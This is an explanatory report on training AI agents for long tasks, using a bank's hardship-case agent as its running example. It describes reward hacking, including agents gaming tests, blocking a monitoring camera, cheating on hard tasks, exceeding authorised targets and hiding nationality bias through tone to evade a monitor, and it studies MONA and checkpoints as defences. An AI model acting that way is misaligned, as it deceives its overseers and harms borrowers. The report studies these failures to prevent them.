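Here $\Phi(s)$, the potential, measures how much progress the agent has made by state $s$. Suppose a hardship case has four milestones worth 0.25 each and $\gamma = 1$. Obtaining the payslips adds 0.25 to the reward and losing that progress subtracts 0.25, so an agent cannot accumulate reward by repeatedly completing and undoing the same milestone. Two attempts that both end in the wrong decision can now score differently if one reached more milestones.

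The exact form of this technique does not change the best policy, because the total extra reward depends only on where a run starts and ends. Wang and colleagues use a looser version without that guarantee, since nobody knows the true potential of a web page, so the choice of milestones can affect what the agent learns to do. If a bank's milestone were "letter sent" rather than "correct letter sent", training would favour sending letters whether or not they were correct.

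On WebArena-Lite, a set of web tasks, MiRA raised the success rate of Google's open model Gemma3-12B from 6.4% to 43.0%. WebRL, the best earlier open system, reached 38.4% by reinforcement learning without these milestones. The 4.6-point difference is a better estimate of what milestones add than MiRA's full 36.6-point gain, but it is still rough because the two systems used different base models. Wang and colleagues also gave Gemini a planning procedure that broke tasks into subgoals as it worked, which raised its success rate by about 10 percentage points without further training. Reinforcement learning is therefore not the only way to improve performance on long tasks.

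### Credit for the useful part of a failed run: MVPO

Zhou and Li's method, MVPO, deals with groups in which every attempt fails. In one example, an agent in a simulated household has to put a cooled mug on a countertop. In one attempt, the agent finds the mug and takes it towards the fridge, while in the others it picks up the wrong object or wanders about. All the attempts score 0, so GRPO treats them alike.

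MVPO groups together points in different attempts that represent the same progress and estimates a potential for each group. The potential rises with the milestones reached and with the share of attempts passing through the group that later succeeded, and falls if the agent tends to loop there. MVPO weights each milestone by how well that milestone predicts later progress. A step gets credit for moving the agent to a point with higher potential, but only where comparing final results would give no signal. This credit fades as the agent succeeds more often.

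The baseline was GiGPO, an extension of GRPO that also compares attempts which pass through the same situation. With a 1.5-billion-weight model, MVPO's success rate was 4.4 percentage points higher on the household tasks and 5.3 points higher on WebShop. With a 7-billion-weight model, the gains were only 1.1 and 2.7 points. MVPO also learned faster, reaching 40% success on the household tasks after 52 training updates, compared with 62 for GiGPO and 73 for GRPO. Zhou and Li did not test models close to the size of today's leading ones, and the smaller gains at 7 billion weights make it uncertain how much MVPO would help models that large.

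The way MVPO assigns credit matters to a regulated firm as much as the gain does, because it credits steps that tend to come before success, whether or not the firm would permit them. If the hardship agent did better in practice cases after opening accounts unrelated to the borrower, this kind of training would reinforce that behaviour unless the developer blocked or penalised it.

### What the reward teaches about asking for help

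Before adding milestones, Wang and colleagues define the reward as 1 when the agent reaches a state that satisfies the goal and 0 otherwise. A run ends at success or after a fixed maximum number of interactions. The agent can take actions such as clicking, typing and scrolling, but it has nobody to consult, so it cannot learn when to consult someone.

Suppose the hardship agent can hand a practice case to an officer, which ends the run. In four attempts, it decides correctly twice, wrongly refuses help once and hands over the case once. If only a correct decision earns a reward, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0 and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so training discourages the handover as strongly as the wrongful refusal.

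Now suppose the developer charges 9 for a wrong decision and 1 for asking, and still pays 1 for a right decision:

| Attempt | Reward, completion only | Advantage | Reward with prices | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decision | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +0.73 |
| Right decision | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +0.73 |
| Wrongful refusal | 0 | −1.00 | −9 | −1.70 |
| Hands case to officer | 0 | −1.00 | −1 | +0.24 |

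Asking has gone from a failure to a better-than-average result. Deciding alone succeeded in two of three attempts, but its average advantage is now slightly negative. For an agent whose chance of being right is $p$, deciding alone is worth $p - 9(1-p)$ and asking is worth $-1$. It should decide alone only if

$$p - 9(1-p) > -1, \quad\text{that is, } p > 0.8$$

More generally, if the penalty is $c$ for a wrong decision and a smaller amount $a$ for asking, the threshold is $(c-a)/(1+c)$. When both penalties are 0, the threshold is 0, and the agent gains by deciding even when it is almost certainly wrong. Raising the penalty for asking to $c$ or above has the same effect, because asking is then at least as bad as making a mistake.

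The result changes if asking doesn't end the run. Suppose the officer always gives the correct answer and the agent then completes the case. Under a completion-only reward with no penalty for asking, consulting the officer never lowers the agent's reward, so the agent may learn to ask about everything. With the reward values above, completing a case with help is worth $1 - 1 = 0$, and the agent should decide alone only when $p > 0.9$. A completion-only reward therefore discourages asking when nobody answers during training or when a question ends the run.

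These thresholds describe what would earn the most reward, and real training may not reach them. The agent has to learn from case histories which cases are doubtful. If two borrowers' files look the same to it, training will produce the same behaviour for both, however different their circumstances. The developer also needs a reliable way to identify wrong decisions, because a mistake that the scoring program misses does not reduce the agent's reward. This allows reward hacking, in which an agent earns the reward without achieving what the developer wanted.

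The penalties that the developer sets for mistakes in training may also be wrong for the bank. A software company might reasonably penalize a mistake lightly if it can undo it, but a wrongful refusal by a bank can make someone lose a home. A bank that cannot retrain the model can still add a checkpoint before every refusal.

More capable agents are not necessarily more likely to persist beyond their permitted limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when tested without its production safeguards, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI designed the test after the Hugging Face incident and does not attribute the improvement to a particular change in the reward, so the result may not extend to a bank's permissions and the incentives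 to exceed them.

### How long are the tasks that agents can complete?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of tasks they can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs an AI agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the agent's results. In simplified form, the curve is

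$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the agent's time horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the agent has a 50% chance of success.

The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In May 2026, METR warned on its regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks then in use. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's updated results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer,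 and some capabilities continued to improve exponentially. On METR's original plot, the length of tasks that leading models could complete had doubled every four months.

A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 16 hours. METR explains that agents usually finish several times faster than a person, partly because they take fewer actions. The figure does not mean that an agent can safely run alone for 16 hours. It also does not convert into an autonomy limit, since one long task might take twenty steps and another two thousand.

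A 50% success rate is also far below what a bank would accept. If $\beta = 1$, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on 4-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 10 minutes. These figures are calculated from the assumed curve, not measured. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because an accurate estimate would need many more tasks and would be highly sensitive to broken ones.

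Failures also cluster on certain tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning an agent would not help a bank with the cases the agent always fails.

Statisticians and commentators have questioned the time horizon scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty hardly increased between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and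 found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The rapid growth is therefore better established than the horizons themselves, which would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people.

### How much of the gain comes from long-horizon training?

Controlled comparisons show that long-horizon reinforcement learning improves performance on the tasks used for training. KLong gained 6.67 points from it after imitation training, and MVPO did better than GiGPO at the same training length. These results cannot be extrapolated to explain the rise in METR's time horizons, which covers much larger models that differ in many ways at once. OpenAI, for example, credits GPT-6 Astra to work across pre-training (the initial learning from large amounts of text), reinforcement learning and alignment.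 A better pre-trained model may succeed at longer tasks without any change in the later stages. The software around a model also matters, since METR chooses and adjusts it before each evaluation.

The timing of recent progress is indirect evidence that reinforcement learning makes agents more capable. The early 2026 post *metr time horizons now 10x year* estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. Reinforcement learning plausibly explains the faster growth, but other parts of training changed during the same period. In August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) observed that large increases in reinforcement learning had not produced any very large jumps, although the doubling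 time had fallen from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135. The evidence is consistent with a substantial contribution from reinforcement learning, but nobody has measured that contribution by publishing a comparison of two leading models trained alike except for the length of their reinforcement-learning tasks.

The evidence is better on which kinds of work have benefited. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and results that a program can check. Newsroom America attributes gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

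Tests on ordinary work also give lower results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those for work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those for work inside Google. Naam compares different kinds of tasks and relies on a conversion from another capability index, so the ratios are only a rough guide to how much ability agents lose outside benchmarks.

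A program can check some regulated work, such as whether a repayment schedule adds up, a refund matches the fee charged, or a letter went out before the legal deadline. Developers could train agents on long sequences of such work much as they train them on code, and a bank might then use those agents under narrow limits. Whether a borrower received the right help is harder to score, because that may depend on a disputed judgment or on what happens to the household over several years. At Wells Fargo, the calculation error that led to wrongful refusals lasted eight years. A reward based on the bank's records from those years would have counted many of those refusals as correct.

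## How errors accumulate over unsupervised steps

An agent that rarely makes a mistake on any one step can still fail most long tasks. Suppose each step is correct with probability $p$, whatever happened before it, and a single mistake ruins the task. The agent must then get every step right, so its chance of completing $n$ steps is

$$P(\text{success}) = \underbrace{p \times p \times \dots \times p}_{n} = p^n$$

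At 99.5% accuracy per step, the hardship agent would complete a 20-step case 90% of the time and a 200-step case 37% of the time. These figures assume that errors are independent and never repaired, whereas a real agent's mistake can lead to others, and agents repair some of their mistakes.

### Ord's constant-hazard model

Most test tasks have no fixed number of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, therefore used METR's measure of length, the time a skilled person needs. He assumed a constant hazard, meaning that an agent which has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each further minute of human work. If $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

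$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

This is $p^n$ with minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes a day's work half the time completes two days' work a quarter of the time. The longest task that the agent can complete with probability $s$ is

$$t_s = h\,\frac{\ln s}{\ln 0.5}$$

For an agent with a 27-hour horizon, this gives about 8.7 hours at 80% success and only 23 minutes at 99%.

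Ord found that his curve fitted METR's early 2025 data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, any of which can cause the whole task to fail, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

### Does the failure rate stay constant?

The model has fitted newer data less well. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's results with a Weibull curve, $S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$, which allows the hazard to change. It is constant if $k = 1$ and falls as the task goes on if $k < 1$. Hamilton estimated $k$ at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted this result and gave up the constant hazard. The choice of curve makes a large difference at high success rates:

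| Curve, for a 27-hour horizon | 80% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
| METR's curve with $\beta = 1$ | 6.8 hours | 16 minutes |
| Weibull with $k = 0.6$ | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes |

Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fits about as well as METR's curve, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". A bank that needs 99% reliability would therefore have to test the agent on the bank's own cases, and would need about 300 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 99%.

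The post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* points out that "80% success" has two meanings. It can mean an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length, which is roughly what METR computes, or on a task picked at random from those of that length. The second standard is harder to meet because some tasks are much harder than average, and it is the relevant one for a bank, which cannot turn away borrowers with complicated finances.

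A curve can fall even if the agent doesn't become more reliable as it works. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours. The agent succeeds on 75% of one-hour tasks and 62% of two-hour tasks. It appears to fail less in the second hour, though its hazard is constant on every task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's kind of curve can never rule out a hazard that rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same tasks provide more information. In METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence of a falling hazard and some evidence of a rising one for several leading models.

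That evidence depends on the first steps of a long task being as hard as the same steps alone, and Zhao found that they can be harder. In one experiment, the open model Qwen3-8B worked through a chain of simple calculations. It got the first 24 right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The task was arithmetic rather than agent work, but the result is another reason to doubt Osogami's inference that safety at one task length implies safety at the next.

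### Small gains in accuracy and mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Small improvements in per-step accuracy $p$ can also greatly lengthen the tasks an agent completes, because its chance of finishing $n$ steps without error is $p^n$. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the 50% horizon, the number of steps at which an agent succeeds half the time, as $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$. This horizon is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A test of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points, even though the agent could complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

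Sinha and colleagues then tested whether accuracy stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total, which required neither planning nor outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

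To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models were more accurate over long histories, but errors in those histories still made them less accurate. This did not happen with versions of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may direct a model towards success instead of continuing the pattern in its text. The models' reasoning also did not refer back to their earlier answers, which is another possible explanation. It is less reassuring for a bank, because an agent handling a hardship case has to use its earlier findings.

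Work from 2026 suggests that the problem persists. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that earlier errors in a conversation could steer models away from answers they had been confident in. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) had models keep a written count while doing simple work, and found that inserted blocks of text damaged the count far more than they damaged the work. An agent might similarly assess each payslip correctly but lose track of which ones it has assessed.

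For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), human annotators examined 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In runs where every step was labelled, a step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous one was wrong. Part of this ratio probably reflects hard tasks, on which agents make many mistakes anyway. If any mistake is fatal, mistakes after the first make no difference to $p^n$. But in a hardship case, an officer might correct a single wrong figure, and a chain of decisions based on that figure is much harder to correct.

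### Mandates that lose influence: FinPersona-Bench

An agent may also drift from its instructions during a long run without making an obvious mistake. *FinPersona-Bench* (Safder, Gull and colleagues, 2026) had 18 language models trade a single asset for 200 simulated days. Each agent had a mandate, a standing instruction to preserve capital, balance risk or pursue aggressive growth. One version received the mandate only in its initial instructions, while the other also received it with each day's market data.

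| Simulated market | Measure | Mandate given once | Mandate restated daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Average distance from the target share of cash (lower is better) | 0.391 | 0.342 |
| Crash | Largest fall from a peak (lower is better) | 26.2% | 22.9% |
| Bubble | Decisions consistent with the asset's true value (higher is better) | 85.9% | 78.4% |

Restating the mandate helped on average in flat markets and crashes but made decisions worse in bubbles, where cautious instructions discouraged agents from buying even when the asset was cheap. In flat markets, reminders to preserve capital improved adherence in 17 of the 18 models, but reminders to pursue growth worsened it in 16 by encouraging agents to trade when there was no reason to.

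In the crash, the gap between the two versions was 4.4 times as large in the last quarter of the simulation as in the first. Safder and colleagues interpret this as the mandate gradually losing its influence. The increase is weaker evidence for that than it appears, because the measure is cumulative and a constant difference in caution could also widen the gap as prices fall. They also describe the agent without reminders as stateless, choosing each trade from its instructions and the current market data. It is therefore unclear how much accumulated text could have crowded out the mandate.

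There is better evidence that reminders have mixed effects, and this applies beyond trading. If a bank reminded its hardship agent at every step to resolve cases promptly, the agent might decide cases before the payslips arrived.

### Can agents repair their own errors?

A strong objection to $p^n$ is that capable agents notice and fix their mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia et al., 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents in desktop and web tasks. Without outside help, the agents recovered from 54.8% of the desktop errors and 32.8% of the web errors, typically within two or three steps. Newer models did better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its desktop errors, compared with 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

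If the agent with 99.5% accuracy per step repaired 55% of its errors before they did harm, its success rate over 200 steps would rise from 37% to 64%. Self-repair therefore helps substantially, but it must be nearly complete to make a long unsupervised run dependable. Duan and colleagues found that agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, but only 18.0% when they recovered from some, about the same as when they recovered from none (20.6%).

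Rahman and colleagues report less optimistic results. After a first mistake, agents still completed the task in 30.5% of runs and never detected the error in 38.5%. Software agents often recovered without noticing their mistakes because their environment gave them rich feedback. Computer-use agents noticed more of their mistakes but lacked such feedback and stayed stuck.

Feedback on an error may arrive too late to help. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined failed runs of tasks averaging more than 60 steps across several applications. Errors of perception, planning and premature stopping went unnoticed for a median of 17 steps, and 60% surfaced only at the final step. When GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took over their own failed runs partway through, they recovered in 22% and 24% of cases. These rates understate how often agents repair their own errors, because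 the sample excludes runs that the agents had already rescued. They do show that even strong models make some errors that they seldom fix alone.

An agent handling hardship requests from borrowers would get prompt feedback if it tried to refund a closed account. It might get none after wrongly refusing a request, since a borrower who believes the refusal letter may give up. The agent is therefore likely to be worst at correcting wrongful refusals, which do the most damage.

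### What a checkpoint buys

A checkpoint adds a chance to catch errors that the agent has missed. Suppose a 200-step case has a check after every 20 steps, and each check catches 90% of faulty segments and never rejects a correct one. The calculation, again with 99.5% accuracy per step, runs as follows:

1. A segment is correct with probability $0.995^{20} \approx 0.905$ and faulty with probability 0.095.
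2. The check misses a tenth of the faulty segments, so a segment is faulty and passes with probability 0.0095.
3. The agent redoes each rejected segment until one passes. A segment that has passed is correct with probability $0.905 / (0.905 + 0.0095) \approx 0.990$.
4. All ten segments are correct with probability $0.990^{10} \approx 0.90$.

Frequent checks raise the success rate from 37% to about 90%, and the agent takes about 219 steps on average instead of 200. A single check at the end that also caught 90% of faulty runs would raise success to 85%, but the agent would need about 465 steps on average because it would have to restart the whole case. The main benefit of frequent checks is therefore less rework, though these figures exclude the effort of checking. Frequent checks also give the reviewer a shorter record to read, and Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges became less accurate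 as runs got longer.

### When errors spread or cannot be undone

The calculation assumes that errors stay in their segment, that the agent can undo them, and that the check really catches 90%. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Checks every 20 steps | Success over 200 steps |
|---|---|
| As above | 90% |
| Only 40% of faults are visible by the end of their segment | 52% |
| A quarter of faulty segments do harm that nobody can undo | 71% |
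| The check catches 30% of faulty segments | 49% |

The 40% in the second row follows from Hu and colleagues' finding that 60% of silent errors surfaced only at the end. A check that compared the agent's work with the original records, instead of waiting for symptoms, could do better. Redoing the latest segment does not remove an error that has spread from an earlier one. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) adds that erasing a mistake from the agent's record makes matters worse if its effects remain in the environment. The bank would have to undo the error in both places, for example by cancelling a wrong repayment schedule and removing it from the agent's notes.

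A clean restart can also reduce errors in later steps. When Zhao gave the model the correct value after step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate fell back to that of a short task. The calculation above omits this benefit, which depends on someone having verified the value.

If a segment contains an action that nobody can undo, checking it afterwards is too late. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved, so a check of the final result would also have passed it. An officer therefore cannot wait until the end of a segment to check a refusal letter.

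The 30% in the last row is closer to what general-purpose AI judges have achieved on a related task. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a run, and the best found it in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. Judging whether a run had failed at all was easier, but every model was biased towards either false alarms or missed failures. Scout, a much smaller model they trained for this task, located mistakes more accurately, so a bank may do better with a specialised checker than with a larger general-purpose model.

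Redoing a segment also helps only if the agent sometimes gets it right. If it always makes the same mistake, a check that misses 10% of faulty segments will eventually pass one, on average at the tenth attempt. The bank should therefore limit the number of retries and then hand the case to an officer.

### Capability and consistency

Whether a retry is likely to help depends on how an agent's results vary when it repeats the same task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures capability by the average success rate of single runs, and reliability by the share of tasks on which every run succeeds. An agent that always solves the same half of its tasks and never the rest has the same capability as one that solves each task in half of its runs. The bank could give the first agent the cases it always solves, if it can identify them, but could not rely on the second for any case.

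*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of single runs, and its estimated rate of succeeding in all 20 was 46.9%. If every task had carried the same 58.3% chance of success, it would have succeeded 20 times in a row on about one task in 50,000, so most of its failures were concentrated on particular tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of tasks at least once, but its rate of succeeding in all 20 runs was only 17.6%. Kimi-K3 would suit a developer who can try repeatedly and keep the best result, while a bank that sends each borrower one decision would do better with the more consistent GPT-6 Astra.

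Published scores often hide this difference because they come from single runs. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five attempts but only 12 of them every time. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that firms repeat their tests, set minimum results beforehand, and report measures such as rule compliance and error severity separately rather than as one score.

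An agent can reach the same outcome through different sequences of steps on different runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures this variation separately from consistency of outcomes because it complicates compliance audits.

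## Why training for long-run results can produce conduct nobody approved

An agent can carry out every step competently and still do something that nobody at the bank wanted. This misdirected competence occurs when the reward measures something other than what the bank wants and the agent learns to do that well. Better training makes failures of skill, such as misreading payslips or losing count, less common. However, more training can make misdirected competence worse, because a more skilful agent finds more ways to earn the reward.

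### Reward hacking in one step and in several

Reward hacking means earning a reward without achieving its purpose. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) divides it into two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. In multi-step reward hacking, an agent earns the reward only by combining at least two steps, none of which is enough on its own.

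Suppose a bank rewards its hardship agent for every case that closes before the legal deadline. The agent sends a borrower a letter asking for eleven documents, the borrower gives up, and the agent closes the case as withdrawn. An officer who reviewed either step alone might miss the problem, because the letter could look thorough and the closure would show that the borrower never replied. The agent gets no reward for the letter itself, but the letter makes the later reward easier to get, so long-horizon training reinforces it. This can happen without the agent intending to deter anyone, as long as it sometimes sends such letters during training.

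*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) describes a hospital AI system that raises its scores on clinical measures by ordering unnecessary tests. A doctor could defend each order, and only the overall pattern would show that care had got worse.

A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), traces much of this behaviour in agents to rewards that depend only on the final outcome. In one common pattern, an agent calls a search tool and then guesses the answer without using the results. If a hardship agent did this, its log would show that it had opened the payslips, even though it had not used them in its decision.

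### How often current models do it

Measured exploit rates vary widely with the model and the difficulty of the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested models on tasks with software tools and found rates from 0% to 13.9%. Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of zero and still completed 88.5% of the tasks, so good performance does not depend on cheating.

The figures are much higher on very hard tasks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The podcast host Robert Wiblin quotes its finding that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on METR's hardest tasks. On one programming task, once METR had made it hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts.

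*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely than earlier models to cheat on complex tasks. This fits the improvement OpenAI measured in GPT-6 Astra on a related test. A bank should still be careful with these averages, because if agents cheat mainly when honest work is unlikely to succeed, the hardship agent will cheat most with borrowers whose finances are hardest to assess.

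### How MONA changes the training

Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward so that the behaviour no longer earns a higher reward. This fails when nobody notices the behaviour, and Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) for that situation.

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours, at step $i$, the action with the highest expected discounted return:

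$$r_i + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j\right]$$

MONA removes the sum over later steps and puts a judgement in its place:

$$r_i^{I} + r_i^{A}$$

Here $r_i^{I}$ is the immediate reward. The approval $r_i^{A}$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects of the rest of the task, made without seeing what happened next. In a language-model agent, training runs as follows:

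1. The agent attempts the whole task, as in ordinary training.
2. The training program cuts the trajectory into single steps.
3. Each step receives its immediate reward and the overseer's approval.
4. The program adjusts the weights as if each step had been a complete task.

The agent can still learn to follow a long plan, but it learns the plan from the overseer's forecasts and not from results. Suppose that an officer rates the hardship agent's first letter, and that a later closure before the deadline earns 1. Both methods receive the same ratings and rewards, with $\gamma = 1$:

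| First letter | Officer's rating | Expected later reward | Score in ordinary training | Score in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for payslips | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Asks for eleven documents | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

The officer slightly prefers the short letter. In ordinary training, the extra later reward outweighs this preference, and the agent learns to send the long one. In MONA, nothing that happens after the letter is sent affects its score, so the agent learns to send the short one, even if the officer doesn't recognise that the long letter drives borrowers away.

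The table also shows a limit of MONA, which would have reinforced the long letter too if the officer had rated it higher for its thoroughness. Farquhar and colleagues prove, in a simplified causal model, that MONA gives the agent no incentive to influence later states or rewards. But the agent still has an incentive to influence whoever rates the current step, for example by writing letters that merely sound considerate.

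### The loan experiment

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings. The most relevant is a lending task. The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model by today's standards. It first read a made-up application for a $5,000 loan and summarised the relevant factors, while a second model penalised any mention of nationality. It then saw only its own summary and accepted or rejected the application, earning +1 if its decision matched the recorded answer and −1 otherwise.

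The researchers had deliberately biased the recorded answers. The answer was "accept" for every Welsh applicant and "reject" for every English one, whereas comparing income with expenses gave the recorded answer only 70% of the time. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

MONA reached roughly this score. The agent given ordinary training exceeded it, which is impossible without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The agent had learned to convey nationality through tone. For example, two applications differed only in that one woman was Welsh and the other English, and each had an income just $355 above her expenses. The summary for the Welsh applicant presented her finances as sound, while the one for the English applicant stressed how little she had left over. When the researchers changed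 only the nationality, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's barely changed.

An auditor who read these summaries one at a time would find each of them reasonable. The bias appears only in the comparison.

The agent might have hidden what it was doing even without a penalty for mentioning nationality. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the agent still conveyed it through tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended to avoid naming nationality before this training began. A bank's agent could therefore conceal a bias even if the bank had never penalised it for showing one openly.

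It is also unclear how far the behaviour was multi-step. Early in training, the slanted summaries swayed an untrained copy of the model almost as much as they swayed the agent, so most of the effect came from the slant alone. Later, the agent became better than the untrained copy at reading the agent's summaries, which suggests that the two steps had begun to work together.

### When approval depends on results

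The most useful result for a bank comes from a variation on the loan task. An untrained copy of the agent made the loan decision, and the outcome determined the summary's approval, which had previously come from a model's judgment. Nationality influenced the decisions again, although each step was still trained separately. An overseer's rating protects against multi-step reward hacking only if it is a forecast that a person can understand, because a rating based on actual outcomes brings back the incentive that MONA removed.

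Much current work on long tasks generates rewards for single steps automatically. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes most of these methods as attempts to get frequent feedback without human labels. MVPO, for example, credits a step according to how often similar attempts later succeeded, so the credit depends on outcomes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* recommends dense feedback on the agent's process as a remedy for reward hacking. In all three of Farquhar and colleagues' settings, however, the ordinary agents received feedback on each step and still cheated, because training passed later rewards back to earlier steps. A developer's assurance that it "rewards the process" therefore doesn't establish whether later rewards also reinforce earlier steps.

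### The other two experiments

In the second setting, an agent wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A model checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the agent wrote the same trivial test ten times, then wrote code that passed it without solving the problem. With MONA, the agent received less of the measured reward but did better on tests the researchers had kept back. The researchers had told the agent to program badly at the start, to leave room for improvement, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of how much MONA would help in normal use.

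In the third setting, Camera Dropbox, an agent pushed boxes into a hole on a small grid. A camera ended the run when it detected the first box going in, but an agent that blocked the camera could score twice. Heath re-examined the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released and confirmed the difference between the ordinary agent and the MONA agent. The ordinary agent ended up cheating in 91.5% of runs, while the MONA agent never cheated and did what the designers intended in 99.9%.

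That MONA agent had a perfect overseer, which no bank has. If a hardship case takes 200 steps and training needs 10,000 attempts, that comes to two million ratings, and in practice another model would have to supply most of them. Heath tried this with simple learned classifiers. The best run produced no cheating, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that mostly fails has few opportunities to cheat. The pilot shows that learned approval is difficult to make useful, but not whether it would stay safe with more training.

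### What MONA gives up

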